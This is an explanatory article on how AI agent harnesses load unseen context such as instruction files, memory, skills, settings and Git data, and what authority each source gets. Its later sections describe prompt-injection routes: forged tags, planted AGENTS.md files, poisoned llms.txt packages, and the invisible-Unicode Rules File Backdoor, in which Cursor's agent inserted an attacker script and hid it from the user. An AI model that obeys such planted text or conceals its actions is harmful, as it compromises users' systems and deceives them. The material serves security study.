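# Implicit Context Inheritance in Agent Harnesses

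## What a model receives besides the user's request

In implicit context inheritance, the software that runs an AI model automatically copies existing text into the model's input. The text can come from files in a project folder, the user's settings, notes saved during an earlier session, or the machine itself (its operating system, the current folder, the date). A user typically starts a task by writing a sentence or two, which the model receives within a much larger body of text. The user did not write most of this text that day and may never have read some of it.

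Implicit context inheritance occurs in AI agents, systems in which a language model runs commands, edits files and calls online services until it finishes a task. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which programmers often use from a terminal. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps, works the same way.

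### The harness and its loop

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The software, settings and control loop that connect it to files, tools and a user make up the agent harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding agents and reduced the matter to a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is everything except the model. Harnesses vary enormously in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, needs about 100 lines of Python and gives its model a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code offers 43 tools along with a permission system and plugins. (An *evaluation* harness is something else. It runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks.)

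In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how the harness handles a user's request. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text it will send to the model in one request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the context and sends everything again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. When the user writes again, the harness sends the model the conversation so far along with the new message.

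Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a security study of twelve harnesses, write the cycle as two equations, which in slightly simplified symbols are:

Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; tools)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

Here Cᵢ is the context in round *i*, M is the model, Tᵢ is the set of tool calls the model picks, and E is the environment in which the harness executes them. Each new context is the old one plus whatever the tools returned. Real contexts do not grow forever, because harnesses replace older text with a summary when space runs short. The user's request is only part of the starting context, and the harness supplies the rest.

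The *Context* page of the OpenClaw agent's documentation distinguishes context from memory. Context is what the model has in its current window. Memory can stay on disk for months, and a stored note has no effect until something copies it into the window.

### "Hello" in a project folder

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types "hello". Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guided tour of a representative session, lists what the harness has loaded by then. In that list, CLAUDE.md is an instruction file, a text file of standing guidance for agents. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, and the harness loads its full text only when the agent uses it. Programmers use Git to record changes to a project, each with a short written message.

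| Text loaded before "hello" | What it contains | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Core instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting | Anthropic |
| Auto memory | Build commands, patterns and mistakes from earlier sessions | The model itself, earlier |
| Environment information | Current folder, operating system, shell, Git status and recent change messages | The machine, and whoever wrote the messages |
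| MCP tool names | What outside tools are available | The tools' developers |
| Skill descriptions | One line for each available skill | The skills' authors |
| User-level CLAUDE.md | Preferences for every project | The user |
| Project CLAUDE.md | Conventions, build commands, notes on the design | Anyone who can edit the project |

Anthropic's tour, *Explore the context window*, marks all seven items as invisible in the terminal, where the user sees an input box. It describes a typed prompt as tiny compared with what has already loaded, and a one-word prompt is an extreme case. The list varies with the setup. In a newer version of the tour, AGENTS.md, a file name that several agents recognise, can replace CLAUDE.md, and a user's own configuration may add more text.

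Who or what produced each item, shown in the right-hand column, matters more than how many items there are. The person who typed "hello" probably wrote the user-level file, if there is one, and perhaps some of the project's file and change messages. Everything else came from a company, a colleague, a stranger, the machine or an earlier run of the model.

### Why harnesses load text unasked

The most obvious reason to supply this context is convenience. A model that isn't told its folder or operating system must spend its first steps finding out. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a harness for personal agents, write in *SemaClaw* that an agent with too little loaded context must keep reconstructing the background. They also warn that irrelevant text dilutes the model's attention.

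According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts with a fresh context window and none of the earlier conversation. Without some store outside the model, the user would have to explain again what the agent had already worked out. Auto memory carries those lessons into later sessions.

Teams also want every member's agent to follow the same conventions, and a CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder gives all the agents the same instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes such files as a form of procedural memory that developers write by hand, which puts knowledge about the project straight into the context so the agent doesn't have to infer it from the code. A rule like "run the tests before committing" may not appear in the code.

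These benefits depend on the harness adding the context automatically, because a developer who had to attach the house rules to every request would probably soon stop.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

The model receives one long input with many origins, and the harness labels each part with a message role, which marks how much authority the text has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses five roles: *system* for messages from OpenAI, *developer* for messages from the maker of the application, *user* for messages from the user, *assistant* for the model's own output, and *tool* for what programs return. The application, not the model, attaches these roles.

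In Codex, up to three messages in a row carry the user label, but the user typed only one of them. Bolin lists the system message, the tool definitions and a set of base instructions first, followed by a developer message about file permissions, network access and when to ask for approval. Another developer message follows if the user's configuration file contains one. If there are instruction files, text from them comes next in a user message. Another user message gives the current folder and shell, and the last one contains the user's "Hello".

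OpenAI intends the user role for what end users write, but also treats it as a "catch-all" for other material the model should receive. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code similarly puts CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt, with an introduction that instructs the model to follow the contents "exactly as written".

When instructions conflict, their labels determine which one the model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages, and then its defaults. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority of their own. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one wins. For example, if an instruction file asks for answers in French and the user later types "answer in English", the model should answer in English, because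 the request has the same rank as the file. It should still answer in French if the user just types "hello", which doesn't conflict with the file.

Models learn to respect this order in training. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name instruction hierarchy, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give it an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Aᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the highest. Then:

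Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Aᵢ, if at least one reply lies in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message requires output in JSON (a data format), the user wants the reply to include the word "kiwi", and a tool result contains an instruction to write plain prose. The system message limits the possible replies to those in JSON, and the user's request limits them further to JSON containing "kiwi". No reply can be both JSON and plain prose, so the tool result's instruction has no effect.

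Guo and colleagues built training exercises that pair a high-ranking instruction with an empty slot for a lower-ranking one. A second model fills the slot with a conflicting instruction, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it to make it more effective. A short program then checks whether the reply satisfies the high-ranking instruction, and the result determines the reward. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. After training, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction more reliably, but it still failed to do so in some tests.

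Even perfect obedience to the hierarchy would leave many cases unsettled, because the ranking resolves conflicts between instructions and much inherited text conflicts with nothing. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, an instruction in a tool message stands if it is compatible with everything ranked above it, whereas the *Model Spec* has models ignore such an instruction unless a higher-ranking one delegates authority to it. The hierarchy also depends on accurate labels. If a harness puts a stranger's text in a user message, the label gives the model no sign that the user did not write it.

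Other companies use similar schemes with fewer labels. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google don't publish an order as explicit as OpenAI's, although Anthropic's documentation gives system instructions precedence over conflicting user instructions.

### Indirect prompt injection

One purpose of the hierarchy is to limit indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads rather than in the user's message. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023. It is possible because a language model receives both commands and data as text. In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks an assistant to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, where an intruder has added a line about switching off two-factor authentication. The assistant should question that line before acting on it.

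Prompt injection requires an attacker, whereas context inheritance happens in every ordinary session, mostly with harmless text. An attacker can use inheritance for injection by writing to a source that the harness loads automatically, such as an instruction file. The injected text may then reach the model with more authority than a web page or a command's output would have.

### Scope, and a source as a triple

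A source's power depends on its scope, meaning how widely it applies, as well as its rank. Li and colleagues distinguish at least three scopes: a single session, one project, and all of a user's projects. A command's output normally lasts only for the session. The harness loads a project's CLAUDE.md whenever someone starts the agent in that folder, and it loads the user-level file in every project.

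They therefore describe each context source as a triple:

Sₖ = (sₖ, ρₖ, σₖ)

The content sₖ is the text that enters the context. The role ρₖ determines whose instruction should prevail in a conflict, and the scope σₖ determines how many later sessions receive the text. Changing only one of these changes the effect the source can have. For example, a sentence in a command's output has little authority and stays in context only briefly. Copying it word for word into a user-level instruction file gives it more authority and includes it in every project.

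The role assigned to a text in the model's input does not depend on who wrote it. In the version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues examined, recent Git commit messages enter at the system level, above anything the user types, even though any contributor to the project may have written them.

### When an inherited input is a hidden channel

The triple leaves out the operator, the person or organisation that starts the agent and is responsible for what it does. An inherited input is a hidden channel if the operator did not choose it, the harness does not display it, or the operator does not know that the harness reads it. "Hidden" does not imply bad intent, and an input can be hidden from one person but not another. The engineer who wrote a project's CLAUDE.md is familiar with it, but a colleague who downloaded the project this morning may not know about it. A file that the user attaches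 by name and the harness then lists on the screen is an ordinary input.

The most obvious case of users not choosing the instructions a model receives is when they work on other people's projects, where the instruction file comes with the code. Users also often see only part of what the model receives. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code loads a rule tied to certain files, the terminal shows a one-line notice with the rule's name but not its text. Anthropic says users can type /context to see a breakdown of what fills the context window, including which CLAUDE.md and memory files loaded.

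That command helps people who already suspect there is something to look for. Zhu and colleagues observe that users typically cannot see the text a harness generates in code, such as the time, the locale or a reminder, but can see the files they set up themselves. Li and colleagues found that vendors often do not clearly disclose what their harnesses load, so an operator who knows every file in a project may still not know which files, or which facts about the machine, will reach the model.

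## Which sources are loaded, when, and with what authority

Harnesses find most of their context by file name and location. Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven harnesses, roughly four million lines, and found that they use fixed methods such as text search, file-name patterns and automatic discovery of Markdown files. None retrieves code by similarity of meaning, as many document-search systems do. A file with the right name in the right folder therefore enters the context even if it is irrelevant to the task.

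The file names and folders that a harness recognizes depend on the harness and often on its version. The comparison below covers Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Hermes Agent (an agent from Nous Research).

### Searching upward from the starting folder

When a developer starts Claude Code in a folder, it looks for CLAUDE.md there and in every folder above it, up to the top of the disk. In Anthropic's example, a session started in foo/bar loads both foo/bar/CLAUDE.md and foo/CLAUDE.md. Claude Code joins the files it finds, highest folder first, so the text nearest the starting folder comes last. In each folder, CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes, follows the shared CLAUDE.md. Before all of these, Claude Code loads the organisation's managed file, which individual users cannot exclude, and then the user's personal file.

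Codex stops searching parent folders sooner. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it goes up only as far as the project root, which by default is the folder containing .git, where Git keeps the project's history. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos*, Codex first loads the personal file from the user's home folder, then the file at the project root, then one file from each folder on the way down to the starting point.

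Hermes Agent follows much the same path inside a Git repository (a project folder that Git tracks). Outside one, it checks only the starting folder. Nous Research's *Context Files* gives the reason: an AGENTS.md planted in the home folder or the machine's shared temporary folder can't leak into unrelated sessions. Claude Code has no such boundary, so a CLAUDE.md that someone leaves in the home folder should load in every project beneath it. (The main text of Li and colleagues has Claude Code stopping at the project's edge, but their own table of paths takes the search to the top of the disk, as Anthropic's documentation does.)

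OpenClaw loads a fixed list of files from a single workspace folder and doesn't search parent folders. The list includes AGENTS.md, SOUL.md (the agent's character), USER.md and MEMORY.md. According to *Workspace Structure*, a walkthrough of OpenClaw's code, AGENTS.md loads first and MEMORY.md last. If a file on the list is missing, OpenClaw puts a short note in its place.

### Subfolders, at launch or on contact

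Folders below the starting point are harder to keep track of because there can be thousands of them. The version of Gemini CLI that Li and colleagues tested searched them level by level at launch, stopping after 200 folders. It loaded every GEMINI.md it found, including files in build folders that people were unlikely to open.

Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* lists three kinds of context files that Gemini CLI loads: a personal file, files in the workspace folders and their parents, and "just-in-time" files. When a tool accesses a folder, Gemini CLI scans that folder and those above it for just-in-time files, up to the edge of the area the user has marked as trusted.

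Harnesses now commonly load instructions when the agent reaches the files they apply to. Claude Code adds a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent reads a file there. It can also tie a rule to a file pattern, such as all TypeScript files under src/api, and load the rule when the agent reads a matching file. After each tool call, Hermes Agent looks for file paths in the call's arguments and checks each path's folder and up to five parents for instruction files, visiting each folder only once per session. OpenCode starts from a file or folder the agent has just read and works upward, adding the nearest instruction file first.

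Nous Research says that loading instructions only as the agent opens files keeps the starting prompt short. It also keeps that prompt the same from turn to turn, so the model provider can reuse earlier processing of it. The drawback is that two runs of the same task in the same folder can load different instructions if the agent opens different files.

### Imports

An instruction file can import other files. In Claude Code, a line such as @README inserts the whole README at that point, and the inserted file can import more files, up to four hops from the original. Li and colleagues found that Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, allows five levels. Gemini CLI and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block, support similar imports.

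Import paths resolve relative to the file that contains them, so the same line can load different files in different folders. Putting the path in backticks turns the import off, so it is easy to confuse mentioning a file with loading it. Anthropic says that splitting a long file into imports makes it tidier but saves no context space, since everything still loads at launch. The first time a project imports a file from outside its own folder, Claude Code lists the files and asks for approval.

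A one-line change to CLAUDE.md can add several long documents to the context. Someone who reads only that top-level file will not see most of the loaded text.

### Overrides and first-found-wins

Claude Code adds its instruction files together. Other harnesses also use rules under which one file shuts out another.

Codex loads at most one file per folder. It looks for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any alternative names in the user's settings, and uses the first that isn't empty. The override replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, but files from other folders still load.

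Hermes Agent loads only the first kind of context file it finds, checking in this order: .hermes.md, AGENTS.override.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, then the Cursor editor's rules file. If a team keeps security rules in CLAUDE.md and build commands in AGENTS.md, Hermes loads only the build commands. It loads SOUL.md regardless of which kind it selects.

Which instruction files OpenCode loads depends on the release. According to its older documentation, OpenCode loads AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md if there is no AGENTS.md, with a similar fallback for the personal file that Claude Code keeps in the home folder. According to the version 2 documentation, it loads only AGENTS.md. A project that has only a CLAUDE.md would lose its instructions after upgrading.

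These fallbacks are part of a wider pattern of harnesses reading one another's files. Cline, a coding agent for editors, loads rules written for Cursor and for Windsurf, another editor. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and describe the trend as convergence turning into imitation. Codex, for example, copied Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (commands that run automatically at set events) word for word and added a tool for importing Claude Code's settings. This is convenient for users, but files written for one agent can still be loaded by others after that agent has been deleted.

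### One folder tree, two harnesses

The following example shows how much the rules can differ. It is adapted from one on Simplified Guide, a how-to site, in which a payments folder has its own tests. The tilde stands for the user's home folder.

```
~/.codex/AGENTS.md       Explain each change in one sentence.
~/.claude/CLAUDE.md      Explain each change in one sentence.

shop/                    (the Git repository)
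  AGENTS.md              Run npm test before each commit.
  AGENTS.override.md     Run the quick tests before each commit.
  CLAUDE.md              @AGENTS.md
  payments/
    AGENTS.md            Run make test-payments before each commit.
    CLAUDE.md            Run make test-payments before each commit.
```

The file shop/CLAUDE.md contains only an import. Anthropic recommended this arrangement in July 2026, when Claude Code read CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md.

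Suppose the developer starts in shop/ and asks for a bug fix in payments/. Codex loads the personal file first. It then checks only shop/, which is both the project root and the starting folder, where it finds AGENTS.override.md and skips AGENTS.md. Vaughan reports that Codex builds this chain once per session, so opening a file in payments/ adds nothing to it. The model could still open payments/AGENTS.md like any other file, but the text would arrive as tool output.

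Claude Code also loads the personal file first. It then loads shop/CLAUDE.md, replacing the import with the text of AGENTS.md. It doesn't look for AGENTS.override.md, so it never loads the quick-test rule. When the agent reads a file in payments/, Claude Code adds that folder's CLAUDE.md to the context.

| Where the session starts | Test rules in Codex | Test rules in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| shop/ | Quick tests | npm test, then make test-payments once the agent reads a file in payments/ |
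| shop/payments/ | Quick tests, make test-payments | npm test, make test-payments |

If someone wrote the override to save time, Codex would run the quick tests and Claude Code would run the full set. Starting one folder lower changes which files Codex loads, but in Claude Code it changes only when the same files load.

In the second row, both harnesses send the payments rule alongside the general one instead of replacing it. The two rules don't conflict, since an agent can run both sets of tests. An author who wants one rule to replace another has to say so in the text, as Simplified Guide does with "instead of npm test". Anthropic warns that if two files contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

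### Size limits and missing text

Finding a file doesn't guarantee that all of it reaches the model.

| Harness | Limit in the documentation | What happens to longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None for CLAUDE.md; 200 lines or 25 KB for the auto memory index | CLAUDE.md loads in full; the rest of the index doesn't load at the start |
| Codex | 32 KiB by default | Codex reads only up to the limit |
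| Gemini CLI | Google states none | |
| Hermes Agent | 20,000 to 500,000 characters per file, depending on the model, unless the user sets a figure; 32,000 for files found on contact | The middle goes and a marker takes its place |
| OpenClaw | 20,000 characters per file and 150,000 in total, by default | A marker shows the cut |

It isn't clear whether the Codex limit applies to each file or to all the project text combined. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack*, describes a combined cap, whereas OpenAI describes the same setting as how much to read from each file. If a project had three 20 KiB files, one at the root and two further down, all three would fit under a per-file limit. Under a combined limit, the root file and part of the next would use up the allowance, and Codex would leave out the file nearest the work, which is usually the most specific.

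When a file is over the limit, Hermes Agent uses 70 percent of the limit for the start of the file and 20 percent for the end. With a limit of 20,000 characters, a 25,000-character file loses 7,000 from the middle, and the marker includes instructions for retrieving them. Hermes Agent also skips a file, with a warning, if reading it takes more than five seconds, which can happen on a cloud drive. OpenClaw can also add a warning when it cuts something. *Workspace Structure* finds a silent cut in OpenClaw's code, but only for files over 2 MB, so the much lower limit, which leaves a marker, will nearly always apply first.

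Harnesses can also omit text for reasons other than length. Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so maintainers can leave notes for each other without taking up context. The agent does see the comments if it opens the file with its reading tool.

### Skills

Of the eleven harnesses Barbaste and colleagues studied, nine recognise the same file name for skills, SKILL.md. Li and colleagues found little agreement on where harnesses look for that file. Nine of the twelve they studied search a shared folder in the user's home, ~/.agents/skills, but most also have their own folders, and several search competitors' folders.

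Harnesses search even the same folder differently. Claude Code looks exactly one level down in .claude/skills, while OpenCode and Goose search every level. Pi, a minimal coding agent, also searches recursively, but it stops descending wherever it finds a SKILL.md, so a skill file placed high in the tree hides all those below it. Kimi CLI, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, checks an ordered list of folders and uses only the first that exists, so an empty .kimi/skills folder disables every skill in the folders after it.

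When two skills share a name, the harness must pick one. Goose keeps the first one it finds, while OpenClaw keeps the last. OpenClaw searches the user's folders before the workspace, so a workspace skill replaces a personal skill of the same name.

Claude Code also finds skills during a session. In the version Li and colleagues tested, whenever the agent touched a file, Claude Code searched that file's folder and the folders above it for .claude/skills, even if the file came from an archive the agent had just downloaded and unpacked elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic has since narrowed this. Since 6 November, if the user has turned on the sandbox for shell commands, skills below the starting folder load only when the user starts Claude Code in the folder that holds them or moves the session there (Anthropic, 2026, changelog). Three days later, Anthropic also stopped skills nested inside Claude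 Code's plugins folder from loading when Claude works on files there.

### Reloading during a session

An edit to an instruction file during a session can take effect immediately, later in the session, or only in the next session. Cline reloads its instruction files every time it calls the model. Codex doesn't rebuild its instruction chain, but it watches its skill folders and loads new or changed skills immediately. Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenClaw handle skills the same way. In the Gemini CLI version that Li and colleagues examined, saving one memory made the harness reload every GEMINI.md in the project. Users can also force a reload with a command.

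OpenClaw caches most of its workspace files and rereads a file when its size or modification time changes. The exception is HEARTBEAT.md, the instructions for the agent's periodic check-ins, which OpenClaw rereads every turn. Its dated daily notes normally stay on disk until the agent searches for them. But after a bare /new or /reset command, the harness can put recent notes into the first turn (OpenClaw, 2026). A user who resets the agent to get a clean start may therefore get more stored text than usual.

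Instructions can also disappear when Claude Code summarises a long conversation. It then rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk but doesn't automatically restore the CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, so a rule for payments/ may survive only to the extent that the summary includes it. In OpenCode, outdated instructions can remain after an edit, because version 2 adds each nested file to the session's history only once. OpenCode advises starting a new session if the change must apply immediately.

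### Settings, folder listings and Git history

Much of the inherited context comes from sources other than instruction files. Settings files can contain instructions or name other places to load them from. In OpenCode, a settings file can list extra instruction files and web addresses. OpenCode fetches the addresses when it loads the settings, waits up to five seconds, and skips any that fail. Instructions from a web address can therefore change without any change to the project, and they can be missing if the connection is slow.

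Codex reads a settings file from every folder between the project root and the folder where it starts. If settings conflict, it uses the one from the file nearest the starting folder. It ignores these files, along with the project's hooks and rules, until the user has marked the project as trusted. OpenAI applies that check to the settings folder, and AGENTS.md is outside that folder.

Harnesses also collect facts about the machine and the project, which Li and colleagues call environment information.

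| Harness | Facts it adds | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Current folder, shell, model, Git status, branch, Git user name, last five commit messages | System |
| OpenCode | Current folder, operating system, date, model, Git status | System |
| Codex | Current folder, shell, date, time zone, network policy | User |
| Gemini CLI | Date, operating system, temporary folder, tree of the project's folders and files | User |
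| Qwen Code | Tree of the project's folders and files | User |
| Cline | File list, files open in the editor, current mode | User |

Claude Code runs Git commands at launch to collect information about the repository. Kimi CLI collects recent commits, branches and uncommitted changes only when it starts a helper agent to explore the project. According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, Hermes Agent's system prompt includes a Git snapshot just after the project's instruction files. OpenClaw's system prompt includes the host, operating system, model and project root.

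File names and commit messages can carry far more of a person's own wording than facts like the date. Anyone who can name a file in a project can put a short sentence into the context of Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or Cline, even if nobody opens the file. Li and colleagues found a less obvious case in Aider, an older open-source coding agent. To work out the user's language, Aider reads four environment variables (small settings that programs inherit from the operating system). It accepts nearly any value that starts with a capital letter and is longer than three characters, so a full sentence would pass.

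### An inventory of twelve harnesses

Li and colleagues made the most complete count of these sources so far. They had a language model read the source code of twelve harnesses and list everything that could enter the context, which gave 463 sources. They excluded 161 whose content nobody outside the vendor could freely choose, such as built-in instructions, and could not build a working test for another 20. They confirmed the remaining 282 at run time by planting random markers in them and checking that the markers reached the model.

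| Harness and version | Confirmed sources | In the system role | Role of project instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.88 | 15 | 11 | User |
| Aider 0.86.3.dev | 16 | 9 | Not listed |
| Kimi CLI 1.33.0 | 17 | 11 | System |
| Codex 0.120.0 | 20 | 12 | User |
| Qwen Code 0.14.4 | 20 | 13 | System |
| Cline 3.77.0 | 22 | 9 | System |
| Hermes Agent 0.9.0 | 24 | 15 | System |
| OpenCode 1.4.3 | 25 | 9 | System |
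| Pi 0.67.68 | 26 | 21 | System |
| Gemini CLI 0.39.0-nightly | 27 | 17 | System, or user if loaded on contact |
| Goose 1.30.0 | 29 | 23 | System |
| OpenClaw 2026.4.12 | 41 | 33 | System |

Instruction and memory files, which people tend to know about, account for only 68 of the 282 sources (24.1 percent). Settings are the largest group, with 97 (34.4 percent). Skills, MCP servers and other add-ons account for 79 (28.0 percent), and environment information for 38 (13.5 percent). The large share for settings fits Barbaste and colleagues' observation that rules for agents' behaviour were moving from prompts into configuration between April and July.

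Most sources (181, or 64.2 percent) apply to one project, while 74 (26.2 percent) apply to all of a user's projects and 27 (9.6 percent) last for a single session. In Codex, however, 15 of the 20 sources apply to all of a user's projects, so someone who reads through a repository before starting Codex there would miss most of the places its context can come from.

Li and colleagues count the same kind of file twice if it can load from both the home folder and the project, so OpenClaw's 41 sources don't necessarily put more text into a session than Claude Code's 15. Their totals are also slightly low. The researchers spent 40 hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand and found 72, of which the automated reading had found 66. Five of the 161 sources they had excluded also turned out to be controllable, including Aider's language setting.

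### System text or user text

Of the confirmed sources, 183 (64.9 percent) enter in the system role, which gives them more authority than anything the user types. Another 60 (21.3 percent) enter in the user role, 30 (10.6 percent) as tool output and 9 (3.2 percent) as the model's own words.

"System" here probably includes some developer messages. Li and colleagues give no separate totals for the developer role, and they place the project files of OpenCode and Pi in the system role in one passage and the developer role in another. Both roles outrank the user, so the comparison with what the user types still holds.

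Harnesses differ most clearly in how they treat a project's instruction file. Codex and Claude Code load it as user text. Li and colleagues name six harnesses that give it the system role (Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi and Qwen Code), and their table of paths adds Goose and Hermes Agent. Suppose the file says to answer in French and the user types "answer in English". In Codex, the model should switch to English, but in Cline the file has more authority than the user's message, so a model that follows the hierarchy strictly should keep answering in French. The file's author cannot choose between these outcomes and may not know which harness a colleague will use.

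Timing can change a file's authority too. Hermes Agent puts the AGENTS.md from the starting folder into the system prompt, but it attaches one from a subfolder to the result of the tool call that led there, with the rank of tool output. Gemini CLI similarly gives a project file the user role instead of the system role when it loads the file only after the agent encounters it. The same file therefore ranks higher if the user starts the agent in that file's folder. An agent can also copy text from a lower-ranked source into a higher-ranked one as it works, so the text's authority can change after it is first loaded.

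These results apply to particular versions, and harnesses change fast. Claude Code isn't open source, and Li and colleagues could analyse version 2.1.88 only because Anthropic's public package included a file that let them recover the code. By early November 2026, Anthropic's changelog had reached version 2.1.288. Li and colleagues report that new releases of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the problems they disclosed. The version of Hermes Agent they tested looked for AGENTS.md only in the starting folder, but Hermes Agent now loads the whole chain of these files from the project root. On 4 November, Anthropic lowered the authority of text that a mod (a type of add-on) attaches to the user's prompt. Claude Code now keeps this text in the user's turn, whereas earlier versions sent it as a system message.

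### Where one source ends and the next begins

A single message often contains text from several sources, and the role label can't distinguish them because it covers the whole message. Almost all the harnesses separate the sources with tags, putting a name in angle brackets before the text and a matching closing tag after it. Gemini CLI puts personal, extension and project instructions in separate tags inside a larger one. Claude Code and Kimi CLI wrap instruction files in a tag that marks them as a reminder from the system.

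These tags are ordinary text. Reserved symbols mark the boundaries between messages, and typed text normally can't reproduce them, but anyone can type an angle bracket. Suppose someone writes a skill description containing a few harmless words, a closing tag, an instruction, and a new opening tag. The harness pastes all of it between its own pair of tags. The model then receives what looks like a complete description, then an instruction that seems to stand outside it, then the start of another description. Nothing in the text shows which tags came from the harness.

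Most harnesses already put skill descriptions in the system role, so the forged tag doesn't raise the text's role. The genuine tag was the only sign that a sentence there came from a skill's author and not from the vendor. Li and colleagues used forged tags in some of their demonstrations, but they report success rates for routes between sources and not for each technique, so how much the forged tags contributed is unknown.

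Cline has the same weakness when it reads the model's replies. It asks the model to request tools by writing tagged text, and it runs whatever it finds in that form. In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, a user told the agent to watch for hidden instructions in a bug report and to print any it found without following them. The model did so, but the printed text contained Cline's tag for writing a file, so Cline wrote the file.

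## Instruction files planted by outsiders

An outsider can plant an instruction on a web page that an agent may read. The agent is more likely to follow the instruction if it is instead in an AGENTS.md file in the folder where someone starts the agent, because the harness then loads it as guidance for the job.

### The same sentence on a web page and in a loaded file

Suppose an outsider plants an instruction to install a certain package before each task. If the agent read it on a web page, it would count as tool output, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives no authority. In AGENTS.md, the same instruction would normally rank at least as high as a user message. A user's request to fix a bug would give the agent no reason to ignore the instruction, because the agent could do both.

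A planted command stands out less in an instruction file than in a news article, because an instruction file consists of commands to an AI agent, and many legitimate ones involve running a program before or after a task. The file also loads in every new session, for everyone who starts an agent in that project.

Attacks through ordinary tool output now often fail. *Agent Data Injection* (2026), which summarises work by Choi and colleagues, reports that injected instructions succeed 0.0 to 0.7 percent of the time on modern agents. In one of the cases below, a planted instruction file succeeded in more than 90 percent of tries. The two tests had different texts and goals, so the gap in success rates doesn't measure the effect of location alone.

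Other results suggest that tool output is still dangerous. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 scored 97.6 percent when a system message conflicted with a user message, but 27.1 percent when a user's instruction conflicted with tool output in coding tasks. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which agents sent sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85 percent of cases. A README is not an instruction file, but developers ask agents to follow one when setting up a project, which gives it some of the user's authority.

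Websites also publish files named llms.txt for agents to read. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 company domains that found 8,265 such files. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when someone ran them, and the first contact came within an hour.

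So an outsider doesn't strictly need a loaded file, but a loaded file ensures that the agent reads the text and gives the model a reason to treat it as an instruction.

### Shared rules files and invisible characters

Programmers share rules files through company repositories and public collections. In March 2025, Ziv Karliner of the security company Pillar Security showed how an attacker could exploit this sharing in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025). The attack, which he named the Rules File Backdoor, hides instructions in a rules file using characters that people can't see.

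Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes some characters with no visible shape. Most have ordinary uses, such as zero-width joiners, which connect letters in certain scripts, and direction marks, which help when a line mixes Hebrew and English. One group, the Tags block, has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character. In hexadecimal notation, the letter A is number 41 and its invisible counterpart is E0041. Adding E0000 to each character's number therefore turns a sentence into invisible text. An editor typically displays nothing, but the model receives the characters and can often decode them.

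Karliner hid an attack in invisible text inside a Cursor rules file whose visible text gave harmless advice about writing web pages. When Karliner asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the agent added a line that loaded a script from an attacker's site. The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it, and the agent's reply to the user left it out. A second demonstration had the same result in GitHub Copilot. Karliner gives no success rate for either product, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible in early 2025 but not how often it worked.

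Cursor's makers replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, and kept that position after Karliner sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. A user could have found the script by reading the HTML, but the instructions that caused it were written in characters that didn't show up in the rules file or on GitHub's review page for proposed changes, so a maintainer could read all the visible text of a poisoned file and approve it. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

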